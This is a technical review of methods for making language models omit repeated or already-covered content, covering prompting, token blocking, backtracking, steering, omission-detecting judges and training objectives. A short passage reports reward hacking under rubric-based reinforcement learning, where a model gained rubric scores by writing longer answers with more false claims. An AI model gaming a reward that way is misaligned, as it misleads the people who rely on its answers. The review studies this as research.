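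An idea's novelty score was the distance between its embedding and that of the closest idea the same model had produced under two plain control prompts. The control prompts scored 0.468 and 0.474, and the four category prompts scored between 0.499 and 0.525. A prompt based on TRIZ, a method for solving engineering problems, scored 0.542 but yielded about 9 ideas per answer, compared with 24 for the best category prompt. These gains are modest and may be slightly inflated, because the control prompts' own ideas are part of the set that novelty is measured against.

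Carichon and colleagues suspect that explicit words such as "wild" and "unconventional" mattered more than elaborate creative methods. But the five models' ideas remained similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology. The prompts contained no growing list, so the study can't show whether models lose track of one. It does suggest that models can produce some ideas that an ordinary request doesn't elicit.

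*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. The variety of Qwen3-8B's answers levelled off as the researchers collected more of them, but much more slowly when they picked the reasoning language at random from about 100. The plateau of 200 research ideas may therefore reflect the prompt Si and colleagues used as much as the number of ideas the model could have produced.

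### Why a longer list can bring more repeats

A shortage of likely answers can make a model look forgetful even when it treats every item on the list the same way throughout. Let m be the probability that an unconstrained answer would be one of the listed items, which is the semantic pressure of the list as a whole. Suppose the instruction makes each listed item 100 times less likely relative to everything else. The chance of a repeat is then

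$$P(\text{repeat}) = \frac{m/100}{m/100 + (1-m)}$$

| Share of likely answers already listed (m) | Chance of a repeat |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

The instruction is equally strong in every row. Repeats become common because the list comes to include nearly everything the model was likely to say. This is only a calculation, and real suppression varies from item to item. But this effect could explain many of the repeated names in Kirsten and colleagues' experiment, where models asked for a famous physicist kept naming a few people, most often Einstein. Such a model may know hundreds of other physicists and still be unlikely to name them.

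An experiment could separate the effect of the list's length from the effect of what is on it. One prompt could exclude the 100 physicists a model names most often, and another could exclude 100 obscure ones. If length alone causes the failures, the model should overlook entries about equally often in both. To measure that, researchers would have to compare each name's probability with and without the exclusion, because the model would seldom name the obscure physicists anyway.

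## Remedies applied when the model answers

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt, restrict which tokens the model may produce, alter its internal vectors, or check what it has written. Each remedy helps with a different step of the task. For example, blocking a word helps a model avoid it, but only after someone has worked out which words to block.

### Asking, blocking and backtracking

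*Don't Say It!* compares several remedies on the same task. The researchers copied 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on the card. The rules also banned the target itself and any word with the same root as a forbidden word, although the prompt didn't mention the ban on the target.

The simplest remedy was to list the forbidden words in the prompt, which leaves every step to the model. Another was to block tokens in advance by setting their logits to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. With backtracking, the model wrote freely while a program checked each finished word. If the word's root matched a forbidden root, the program went back to the word's first token, blocked that token at that position and let the model continue. Blocking and backtracking both fix the step where the model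 must hold back a forbidden word.

The table shows how many descriptions followed the rules. Gemma 3 4B is a small model from Google, and gpt-oss-20b is an open model from OpenAI.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Forbidden words in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
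| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Internal features steered | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

With the plain prompt, gpt-oss-20b failed on 5 cards with reasoning on and 54 with it off. Reasoning lets the model compare a draft with the list before it answers, so it can help the model both notice repeats and leave them out. With reasoning on, the prompt alone worked better than either kind of blocking.

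Nearly all the failures under blocking were descriptions that contained the target. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target in 17.5% of its descriptions under both methods, compared with 3.1% under the prompt. Neither method blocked the target, which may be the most natural word left once the obvious clues are unavailable.

Blocking in advance also removes permitted words. One card forbids the phrase "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation. The program treated "per" and "la" as forbidden roots and blocked 2,171 tokens, including the beginning of "larghezza" (width). On average, it blocked 469 of the model's 262,145 tokens per card. Backtracking avoids this because it acts only on complete words.

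The difference between token blocking and backtracking matters more with long lists. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried both methods to stop Gemma 3 12B from using up to 8,000 words and phrases that language models overuse. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. With 8,000 words and phrases on the list, token blocking reduced the writing quality score to 28 out of 100. Backtracking removed everything on the list without lowering quality, but it cut generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

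Their version can also discourage a pattern without banning it. When the pattern appears, the program returns to its first token and lowers that token's probability:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The number s, from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the ban. At s = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.9 drops to 0.09. The alternatives have a combined probability of 0.1, so the model still picks the token about 47% of the time. At s = 1, the model almost never picks it. A mild penalty would suit a word such as "buses", which an answer about the bridge may need.

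A description in Taboo must follow the rules and also let someone guess the word. To test this, the researchers had Gemma read its own descriptions and checked whether the target's first token was among its ten most probable next tokens. This was true for 24.7% of the unconstrained descriptions, 11.3% of those written under the prompt, 17.5% with blocking in advance and 17.0% with backtracking. The researchers suggest that blocking forces the model to find a precise paraphrase, whereas instructions make it cautious and vague.

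People also guessed correctly more often from the blocked descriptions (38.1%, or about 24 of 63 guesses) than from the prompted ones (23.4%, or about 15 of 64), but with so few guesses the difference could be chance. Both kinds of description were poor. With tokens blocked, for example, Gemma described semolina as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear. When another person had written the description with time to think, people guessed 85% of the targets.

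### One idea, many wordings

A synonym is a good answer in Taboo, but a failure when the instruction is not to repeat a supplied text. If a developer blocks "closes", "3" and "May" to stop a model from repeating the first sentence of the bridge notice, the model can still write that the bridge shuts at the start of next month.

Some arithmetic shows how much of an idea's wording a developer would have to block. Let q be the probability that an answer states the idea in any wording, and b the probability of the wordings on the block list. If blocking spreads the lost probability evenly over all other answers, the chance that the model still states the idea is

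$$\frac{q-b}{1-b}$$

With q at 0.8, blocking wordings that make up three quarters of the idea's probability (b = 0.6) only reduces the chance of repeating the idea to 50%. Reducing it to 10% requires blocking about 97% of that probability. The real result could easily be worse, because blocking works one token at a time. If "closes" is blocked after "The bridge", the most likely replacement is another verb with the same meaning.

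A longer block list also removes more of what the answer needs, because token blocking excludes spellings when the aim is to exclude meanings. Blocking "buses" would rule out the new timetable, and blocking "3" would rule out a correction that moves the closure to 3 June.

### Steering internal features

Changing the model's internal vectors should, in principle, get around the problem of wording. For this, *Don't Say It!* used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal vector into a few active features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For each forbidden word, the researchers found the feature that responded most strongly to it in Gemma. They then averaged the directions of a card's features into a vector d and pushed the running vector h away from it:

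$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert d, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Gemma used a forbidden word verbatim in 31.4% of its descriptions and a related form in another 11.9%. The prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, so naming them can't have caused these failures.

Even the 55.7% success rate may overstate how well steering works, because 44.8% of the steered descriptions shown to human guessers switched partly or wholly into another language, usually English, French or Spanish. A description in English is unlikely to contain an Italian root, so some of the compliance may come from the change of language.

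Better steering vectors narrow the gap with prompting but don't close it. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for each concept on 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. They then reversed the vector to suppress the concept, such as terms related to apple trees, and tested it on requests that encouraged the model to mention it. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for avoiding the concept, following the rest of the request and reading fluently. Across Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, an instruction in the prompt scored between 1.26 and 1.45, and the better of two kinds of steering vector scored between 0.86 and 1.21.

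None of these experiments involved suppressing a specific fact. A vector trained to suppress the bridge's closing date might also make the model less likely to mention bridges and dates in general, which would make the new facts harder to state. Training a vector for every fact in a supplied text would be a lot of work for a single answer.

### Generate, then filter

Another approach is to let the model write freely and remove the repeats afterwards. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) did this to make multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them.

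The prompt for each new question included every question already accepted for that chapter, with an instruction to avoid near-duplicates. Two questions counted as near-duplicates if they tested the same concept or needed the same reasoning, even with different numbers and a different story. When a chapter was finished, a filter turned each question and its correct answer into an embedding. The filter then went through the questions in order and discarded any with a cosine similarity above 0.90 to one it had kept.

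| Subject | Accepted by the checker | Removed by the filter | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1,003 | 33 | 3.3% |
| Personal finance | 213 | 14 | 6.6% |
| Corporate finance | 790 | 104 | 13.2% |
| Total | 2,006 | 151 | 7.5% |

So the instruction didn't remove the need for a filter, even with two of the strongest models of early 2026. The instruction may still have helped a lot, but Islam and colleagues didn't run the system without it. The totals imply the models wrote about 40 candidates per chapter for corporate finance and 20 for the other subjects. This fits the idea that repeats become more common as the list grows, although the subjects differ and a longer list also gives the filter more pairs to match.

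The filter's standard is narrower than the prompt's. Two questions that need the same reasoning but use different stories may have quite different embeddings, in which case the filter would keep both. A manual check of a random tenth of the chapters found no near-duplicates, which suggests that few obvious ones remained.

Filtering makes up for the model's failure to compare its output with what has already been said and hold back repeats, and it requires little extra generation when most of the output is new. At a removal rate of 7.5%, a developer needs about 108 accepted questions to keep 100 after filtering. In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's experiment with research ideas, only 5% were new, so the same method needed 2,000 drafts to yield 100 new ideas. Filtering whole items also can't separate the bus timetable from the bus route when both are in one sentence, which requires checking individual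 facts.

### Why judges miss omissions

The obvious way to find out what one text lacks compared with another is to give both to a language model and ask. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this on notes that AI tools write after medical consultations. A judge model read the consultation transcript and the note, then looked for errors.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs, the copy left out a fact established in the transcript, and in 202 it added or altered something. They used 495 of the pairs to compare eight simple judges, one for each combination of three choices: whether to ask only about unsupported statements or also about missing ones, whether to request a yes or no or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times.

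The main measure is how often the judge scored the flawed note below the clean version, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. On this measure, the eight judges got between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. A Gemini model showed the same gap with two of the designs.

In practice, a judge sees a single note, with no perfect version to compare it with. The best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the perfect ones. The best yes-or-no judge flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions, but also 32.1% of the perfect ones.

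Several common fixes did little:

- **Rewording.** The prompt of one judge already in commercial use said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%, but this judge flagged 12.1% of perfect notes under all three wordings.
- **Voting.** Asking eight times and combining the answers raised the pair score on omissions by an average of only 0.036.
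- **Prompt optimisation.** An automatic optimiser rewrote prompts and kept versions that scored better. One winner gained 5.2 points on the notes used to select it, then scored 2.3 points below the original on new notes.

The researchers' explanation, like the one Fu and colleagues gave for missing lines, is that the judge can point to an added statement but has no text to point to when something is omitted.

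### List the facts, then check each one

Replacing the open question with a series of closed ones helped. In the researchers' pipeline, one model call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak entries and grades the importance of the rest. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The optimiser had independently produced a similar procedure in one of its earlier prompts. That prompt told the judge to list the transcript's facts and look for each one, but the judge ran with reasoning off and a limit of 1,024 tokens, which left little room to do so. With reasoning on and a limit of 12,000 tokens, the same prompt worked much better.

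| Judge | Pairs with omissions ranked correctly | Notes with omissions flagged | Perfect notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge with scores | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% | not given |
| Pipeline | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One prompt that lists and checks, with reasoning | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

In a separate comparison on 151 pairs, a plain judge scored 0.570 on omissions. The judge scored 0.634 when it was given the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score. A simpler pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact scored 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts account for the rest.

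Averaging the verdicts loses much of their information. With about 38 facts per note, one missing fact changes the average by less than 3 points. On the same 151 pairs, averaging detected 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging every note with an absent critical fact detected 20.6%. Both methods flagged 2.1% of perfect notes.

Both methods still failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, such as when the examination section lacked a finding that the diagnosis mentioned. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged 4, about the rate at which it flagged perfect notes. The researchers defend treating these facts as missing because the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 cases they built, so a reader has to go through the whole note to find it.

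The detection rates warrant caution. The researchers build commercial evaluation tools, and their pipeline resembles the procedure they used to construct the test. A cruder fact-checking method with its own prompts ranked the pairs about as well, so that resemblance is less of a worry. However, among 261 notes from commercial products, the pipeline flagged 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had found no errors, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. The review may have missed omissions in some of those notes, but the thresholds from the test clearly didn't carry over.

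### The procedure on the bridge notice

The clinical pipeline looks for a set difference, the facts in the transcript that the note lacks. An exclusion constraint asks for the facts in a draft answer that the supplied text lacks. The draft therefore takes the place of the transcript, and the notice takes the place of the note. Nobody appears to have tested the procedure for this purpose, so the following is a proposal:

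1. List the facts in the notice, including those that follow from several sentences. The list has the closing date, the length of the repairs, the bus route and a reopening date around 14 June.
2. Draft an answer with everything relevant, whether or not the notice covers it. Trying to avoid repeats at this stage could make the model leave out new facts too.
3. Split the draft into atomic facts, in a separate call that doesn't see the notice.
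4. Check each fact against the list and the notice. Ask for the evidence as well as the verdict.
5. Delete the covered facts.
6. Rewrite the rest as an answer, or say that there is nothing to add. Then check the new version.

If the draft contains the five familiar candidates, step 3 splits them into six facts, and step 4 should give these verdicts:

| Fact in the draft | Evidence in the notice | Verdict |
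|---|---|---|
| The closure begins in early May | "closes on 3 May" | Delete |
| The bridge reopens in mid-June | 3 May plus six weeks | Delete |
| Buses will use Mill Road | "diverted through Mill Road" | Delete |
| Buses will run every 20 minutes | None | Keep |
| Repairs will cost 2 million pounds | None | Keep |
| Cyclists may still cross | None | Keep |

The final answer could be "Buses will run every 20 minutes. Repairs will cost 2 million pounds, and cyclists may still cross." If it began "Diverted buses" instead, it would bring back a fact that step 5 had deleted. This is a real risk. When the clinical researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 55 of their 126 attempts failed the checks. Most failed because the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. But repetition within the notice is harmless, because one mention is enough to show that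 a fact is covered.

### Costs and likely errors

The first pass over the bridge answer takes ten calls if each check is a separate call: one each to list, draft, split and rewrite, and six to check. Checking the rewritten answer adds four more. Long texts would cost much more, although the procedure doesn't need the importance grades that made up 71% of the clinical pipeline's cost. Putting all the checks in one call would be cheaper. The clinical prompt that did everything in one call cost about a tenth as much as the pipeline, but it ranked fewer pairs correctly.

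Listing is probably the weakest step, since Chen and colleagues found that models are worse at listing items than at judging them. If the list lacks the reopening date, the checker may accept "mid-June" as new, so step 4 uses the notice as well as the list.

Splitting can also go wrong. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a system that rewrites facts that make no sense alone, then removes redundant ones because the added context creates overlap. In the bridge answer, "they run every 20 minutes" doesn't make clear what "they" refers to. If the rewriter replaces "they" with "buses diverted through Mill Road", the new fact repeats an old one, and the checker might delete both.

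The effect of wrong verdicts depends on their direction. Suppose a draft has n new facts and c covered ones, and the checker catches a share h of the covered facts but wrongly deletes a share f of the new ones. If the rewriting adds no errors, the novelty precision of the final answer is

$$\frac{n(1-f)}{n(1-f)+c(1-h)}$$

and novelty recall falls to 1 − f times what it was in the draft. For the bridge draft, n and c are both 3. With invented but plausible values of 0.8 for h and 0.1 for f, precision rises from 0.5 to 0.82 on average, and recall falls from 1 to 0.9. The clinical detection rates can't supply the real values, because they count whole notes and depend on which facts the pipeline graded as critical.

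Checking a draft for repetition can't add missing facts, and it would let an invented fact, such as a toll, pass as new. The clinical pipeline had the same weakness, scoring only 0.661 on added or altered content. A system would therefore need a separate check for truth.

The closest existing remedy for missing facts is the audit by Joshi and colleagues. In each round, a model writes five search questions about topics not yet covered, and each question must include a name, number or date from the original question or answer. Any new topics go on the list for the next round. The audit normally stops when a round finds nothing new, or after three rounds.

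On a collection of COVID-19 research, human annotators examined 123 relevant documents that this audit had found and three ordinary searches had missed. They judged that 78.9% added information to the original answer. The audit takes 250 to 500 model calls per question, so Joshi and colleagues recommend it for periodic checks rather than for every answer.

A fair test of the bridge procedure would compare it with a single prompt that has the same number of tokens for reasoning. Reasoning alone raised the plain clinical judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 and gpt-oss-20b's score at Taboo from 72.2% to 97.4%. If a reasoning model already lists and checks facts before it answers, the procedure's extra calls may add little.

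## Training models to leave out what is already there

Checking a draft for repeats takes extra model calls for every question. A developer who can change the model could instead train it to leave out facts that have already been covered. That training has to overcome the model's existing tendency to give complete answers, which is what most people who ask a question want.

### What ordinary training rewards

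After pre-training, developers often collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and have people or a model choose the better one. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

A common worry is that this process favours length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, and that training amplifies even a slight skew. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests this is because longer answers in the training data tend to be more comprehensive.

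In some recent data, the preference for length is small. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. In *PIKA* (2025), the reward model picked the longest of five answers for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found the opposite bias in four newer reward models. On mathematics problems, these models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 75% to 85% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but 56% to 71% when it was verbose.

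Completeness seems to matter more than length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, because those answers covered more of the points on the rubric. But two families of models had nearly equal average scores, even though one wrote answers more than twice as long as the other's. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that similarly concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

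Rewarding completeness makes sense for an ordinary question but becomes a problem under an exclusion constraint, because a complete account of the bridge closure includes the closing date even when the prompt says to leave it out. None of these studies used such prompts, so the harm is an inference.

*YIELD* (2026), a project on training models to interview people, hints that human raters may overlook repetition. Crowd workers rated the next question in an interview on how well it moved the conversation forward. Questions from a prompted model averaged 4.25 out of 5, and the human interviewers' questions averaged 3.89. Yet by an automatic measure based on embeddings, the prompted models' questions stayed closer to what the speakers had already said. They were also longer, and the researchers think the raters scored them higher because they were fuller. The automatic measure is also only a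 rough guide, since randomly shuffled conversations scored highest on it.

### Instructions that go against trained habits

If training creates habits, models should have more trouble with instructions that go against those habits. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. They listed the conventions that annotators follow when writing example answers for fine-tuning, then devised eight types of task that break them. Some tasks require deliberate typing errors or wrong answers. Others give an instruction and cancel it later in the same prompt, or pose a multiple-choice question whose options are all wrong.

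Two of the types are exclusion constraints. One asks for code without comments, and the other for text without lists or paragraph breaks. Language models graded the answers, with 98% accuracy on a set that experts had scored. The table gives some of the English results.

| Model | All eight types | Code without comments | Text without lists or paragraph breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 76% | 83% | 68% |
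| GPT-5, high effort | 74% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 76% | 57% |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67% | 80% | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 54% | 80% | 58% |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 40% | 85% | 22% |
| Qwen3 30B, no reasoning | 30% | 76% | 16% |

Reasoning helped a lot, as it did in the game of Taboo. But the two exclusion columns differ so much that a conflict with trained habits can't be the whole explanation. Comments and lists are both standard practice, yet the larger Qwen model without reasoning left out comments 85% of the time and left out lists and paragraph breaks only 22% of the time. Perhaps programmers ask for code without comments often enough that fine-tuning covers it. The formatting instruction also bans several things at once.

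The researchers also sampled 32 answers to each question and counted only the best. Four of the five models then scored about 90% or higher, which the researchers take as a sign that the models are capable of the tasks and that suitable training would help. But part of the gain could come from grading errors. If the grader had an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing each bad answer, it would have a 48% chance of passing at least one out of 32.

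The benchmark also doesn't compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, so it can't show that fine-tuning caused the failures. And none of its eight types requires a model to leave out what a text already covers.

### Three training objectives

Suppose a training example has a prompt x that rules out an answer y⁻, along with an acceptable alternative y⁺. Yoon and colleagues compare three standard ways to use such an example. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the acceptable answer, so its loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

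$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

Unlikelihood training uses only the forbidden answer and lowers its probability. If T is the set of token positions where the penalty applies, the loss is

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \log\bigl(1 - p(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\bigr)$$

The loss for a single forbidden token is 2.3 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. The formula does not determine which other tokens receive the probability that the forbidden token loses.

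Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses both answers. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training, whose probabilities are p_ref:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\gamma\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The number γ sets the scale. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose training cuts the probability of the forbidden answer from 0.9 to 0.0009 and that of the acceptable one from 0.01 to 0.001. The bracket rises from 0 to 4.6, which lowers the loss, even though almost all of the probability has moved to other text.

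Researchers used unlikelihood training early on to reduce repetition and contradictions in generated text, according to *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024). The paper's own method tries to lower the probability of tokens marked as bad while keeping the rest of the model's predictions as close as possible to the original.

### Pairs made from an answer and its revision

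DPO needs pairs in which one answer breaks the constraint and the other follows it. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, found an easy way to make them. A model writes an answer that breaks the constraint, then criticises and revises it. The original becomes the rejected answer, and the revision becomes the preferred one. Earlier methods had a model rank several answers, which gives less control over how the two answers in a pair differ.

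In their task, a chatbot's instructions forbid one subject, called the Pink Elephant, and offer a similar one, the Grey Elephant, to discuss instead. GPT-4 generated about 2,500 of these pairs, such as Nike and Adidas. A 70-billion-parameter model, StableBeluga2, planned and wrote conversations that began with the permitted subject and drifted until the chatbot mentioned the forbidden one. The same model then rewrote the chatbot's last turn to remove the mention. After Castricato and colleagues filtered out conversations with a mention in the wrong place, 162,000 remained.

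They trained two OpenHermes models, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and tested them on pairs of subjects that were not in the training data. The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden subject. GPT-4 judged the answers, and it agreed with one human annotator 98.5% of the time and with another 94.5% of the time.

| Model | No instruction to avoid it | Told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
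| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the instruction made no difference to how often the 13B model mentioned the subjects it ruled out. After training, the instruction cut those mentions by more than half, which put the model close to GPT-4. The first column shows that the models had learned to act on the instruction and not simply to avoid the kinds of subject in the training data, since they still mentioned these subjects as often as before when nothing in the prompt ruled them out. Scores on general benchmarks changed little.

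The test conversations came from the same process as the training data, and in some of them the user asked about the forbidden subject directly. With the method, about one answer in seven still mentioned the subject. Castricato and colleagues left bans on whole categories, and on two or more things at once, to future work.

The best models now rarely break simple bans like those in the benchmark by Purpura and colleagues, but that doesn't show how developers trained them. Nobody appears to have applied the answer-and-revision method to a supplied text.

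This training could work in principle. A model could write a full answer about the bridge, then delete whatever the notice covers, and the shortened answer would be the preferred one. However, the preferred answer would nearly always be shorter, so the model might just learn to write less. To prevent that, the training data would also need prompts with a less informative notice, where the fuller answer is better.

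Castricato and colleagues also found that when the reviser could see the plan for the conversation, which mentioned the forbidden subject, it often failed to remove the mention. They solved this by hiding the plan, but that would not work here, because a model that revises an answer about the bridge has to see the notice.

### Pushing harder against a confident answer

In an October 2026 study, Yoon and colleagues tested all three objectives on negated questions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and looked for the cause of the failures. Their benchmark has 105,048 examples from six sources, with four kinds of negation, and covers facts, logical reasoning and questions about images. When models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

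Models also tended to use one substitute more often than others. If the usual substitute for a city is Paris, it works well for a question about Spain but badly for one about France.

Yoon and colleagues found that adding a negation consistently shifts the vector at the end of the prompt in Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely. Subtracting this shift brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. In the later layers, some attention heads then draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others strengthen the category, so the answer is still a city. Individual units in the feed-forward networks then promote particular cities, which tend to be the same whatever the original answer was.

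The model therefore weakens one answer and strengthens one it already tends to produce, without reliably using the first to determine what to exclude. The study contrasts this with psychological accounts in which people recall the original meaning and use it to decide what to exclude, though it didn't test people itself.

The same changes occurred in failures but were weaker. One attention head cut its attention to words such as "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% in successes, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures. When the researchers doubled the change in 256 of the feed-forward units, the model stopped repeating the original answer in 41% of the failures. This fits Rana's finding that an instruction often makes a forbidden word less likely, but not by enough to keep the model from using it.

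Their remedy, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), exaggerates the change that the negation already causes. Let z be the model's logits for the original question and z′ its logits for the negated one. The training target is

$$\tilde{z} = z + \beta\,(z' - z), \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

The method uses the smallest β at which some other token leads the original answer by the same margin that the original answer had over the second-ranked token on the original question.

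Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6, and the negation changes these to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still has the higher logit. The target multiplies these changes by β, giving logits of 10 − 2β for "Madrid" and 6 + β for "Paris", so "Paris" leads by 3β − 4. For "Paris" to lead by 4, β has to be 8/3, which gives "Madrid" 4.7 and "Paris" 8.7. If the model were more confident in its original answer, β would have to be larger. The model then learns to match the target's probabilities on the negated question, while a second term in the loss discourages changes to its answers on ordinary questions.

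Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with each method on 14,951 pairs of questions from one of their six sources. All the methods used the same second term. The second and third columns of the table show how often the model gave a different answer under negation. The next two show results on the five sources not used in training. Diversity is 100% minus the most common answer's share of all answers in each category.

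| Method | Changed answer, training source | Changed answer, other sources | Right kind of answer | Diversity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| DPO | 100% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

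Unlikelihood training and DPO removed the original answer most effectively, but often replaced it with the wrong kind of thing. This is unsurprising given their formulas, since unlikelihood training doesn't specify a replacement and DPO can lower the probability of both the original answer and the preferred one.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model still gave the right kind of answer but often repeated the same one. Its diversity on the training source was only 8.0%, so a single answer made up about 92% of the replies in a typical category. The training data may explain this. Each alternative came from a randomly chosen question of the same type, so the model couldn't use the prompt to predict it, and one popular guess would do about as well as any other.

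A stock answer fails when it is the answer the model must avoid. In those cases, supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%. This breakdown must cover different cases from the table, because all of ALiT's figures in the breakdown are well below its overall rates. Still, the breakdown suggests that ALiT strengthens the existing mechanism without teaching the model to work out what to exclude.

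General ability is the average score on four benchmarks, which test knowledge, common sense, mathematics and instruction following. The abstract says that ALiT harms general ability less than standard methods do, but unlikelihood training scored slightly higher than ALiT on this average. All the differences are about one point or less, and there appears to have been only one training run per method.

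Adapting ALiT to a supplied text would be difficult. It sets its target at the first token of a short answer, but a fact the text already covers can appear anywhere in a long answer and in any wording. ALiT also works by exaggerating the instruction's effect, so the instruction must already have some effect. If a model doesn't detect that "mid-June" follows from the notice, the instruction leaves that fact's probability unchanged.

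### Rewards for what an answer leaves out

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model writes, not a reference answer for each prompt. Among constraints that a program can check, bans are a minority in training data. In about 5,000 prompts from one training set, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counted 2,797 requirements to include something and 718 to leave something out. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model on constraints from the same set and reports clear gains for most types, but it groups all keyword constraints together, so its results don't show whether the model got better at avoiding words.

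For open-ended questions, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model checks one by one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the criteria in one collection and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for avoiding something or being correct, which they counted together. After training on medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, while its score on the criteria for avoiding something or being correct fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

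After training, the model's answers were longer and contained more false claims. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared answers without it.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried to fix this with a reward named FORK. Its recall R is the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that the answer meets. Its precision P is the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines them:

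$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β above 1, recall counts for more. To decide whether a sentence is necessary, the judge gives each criterion one point of credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address it. If two sentences say the same thing, each gets half the credit. A sentence with too little total credit counts as unnecessary.

| Reward used in training | Presence criteria met | Absence criteria met |
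|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Standard rubric | 35.3% | 37.2% |
| Rubric plus criteria added during training | 38.5% | 36.9% |
| Rubric plus general criteria for necessity and accuracy | 37.3% | 34.0% |
| FORK, β = 1.25 | 34.9% | 42.9% |

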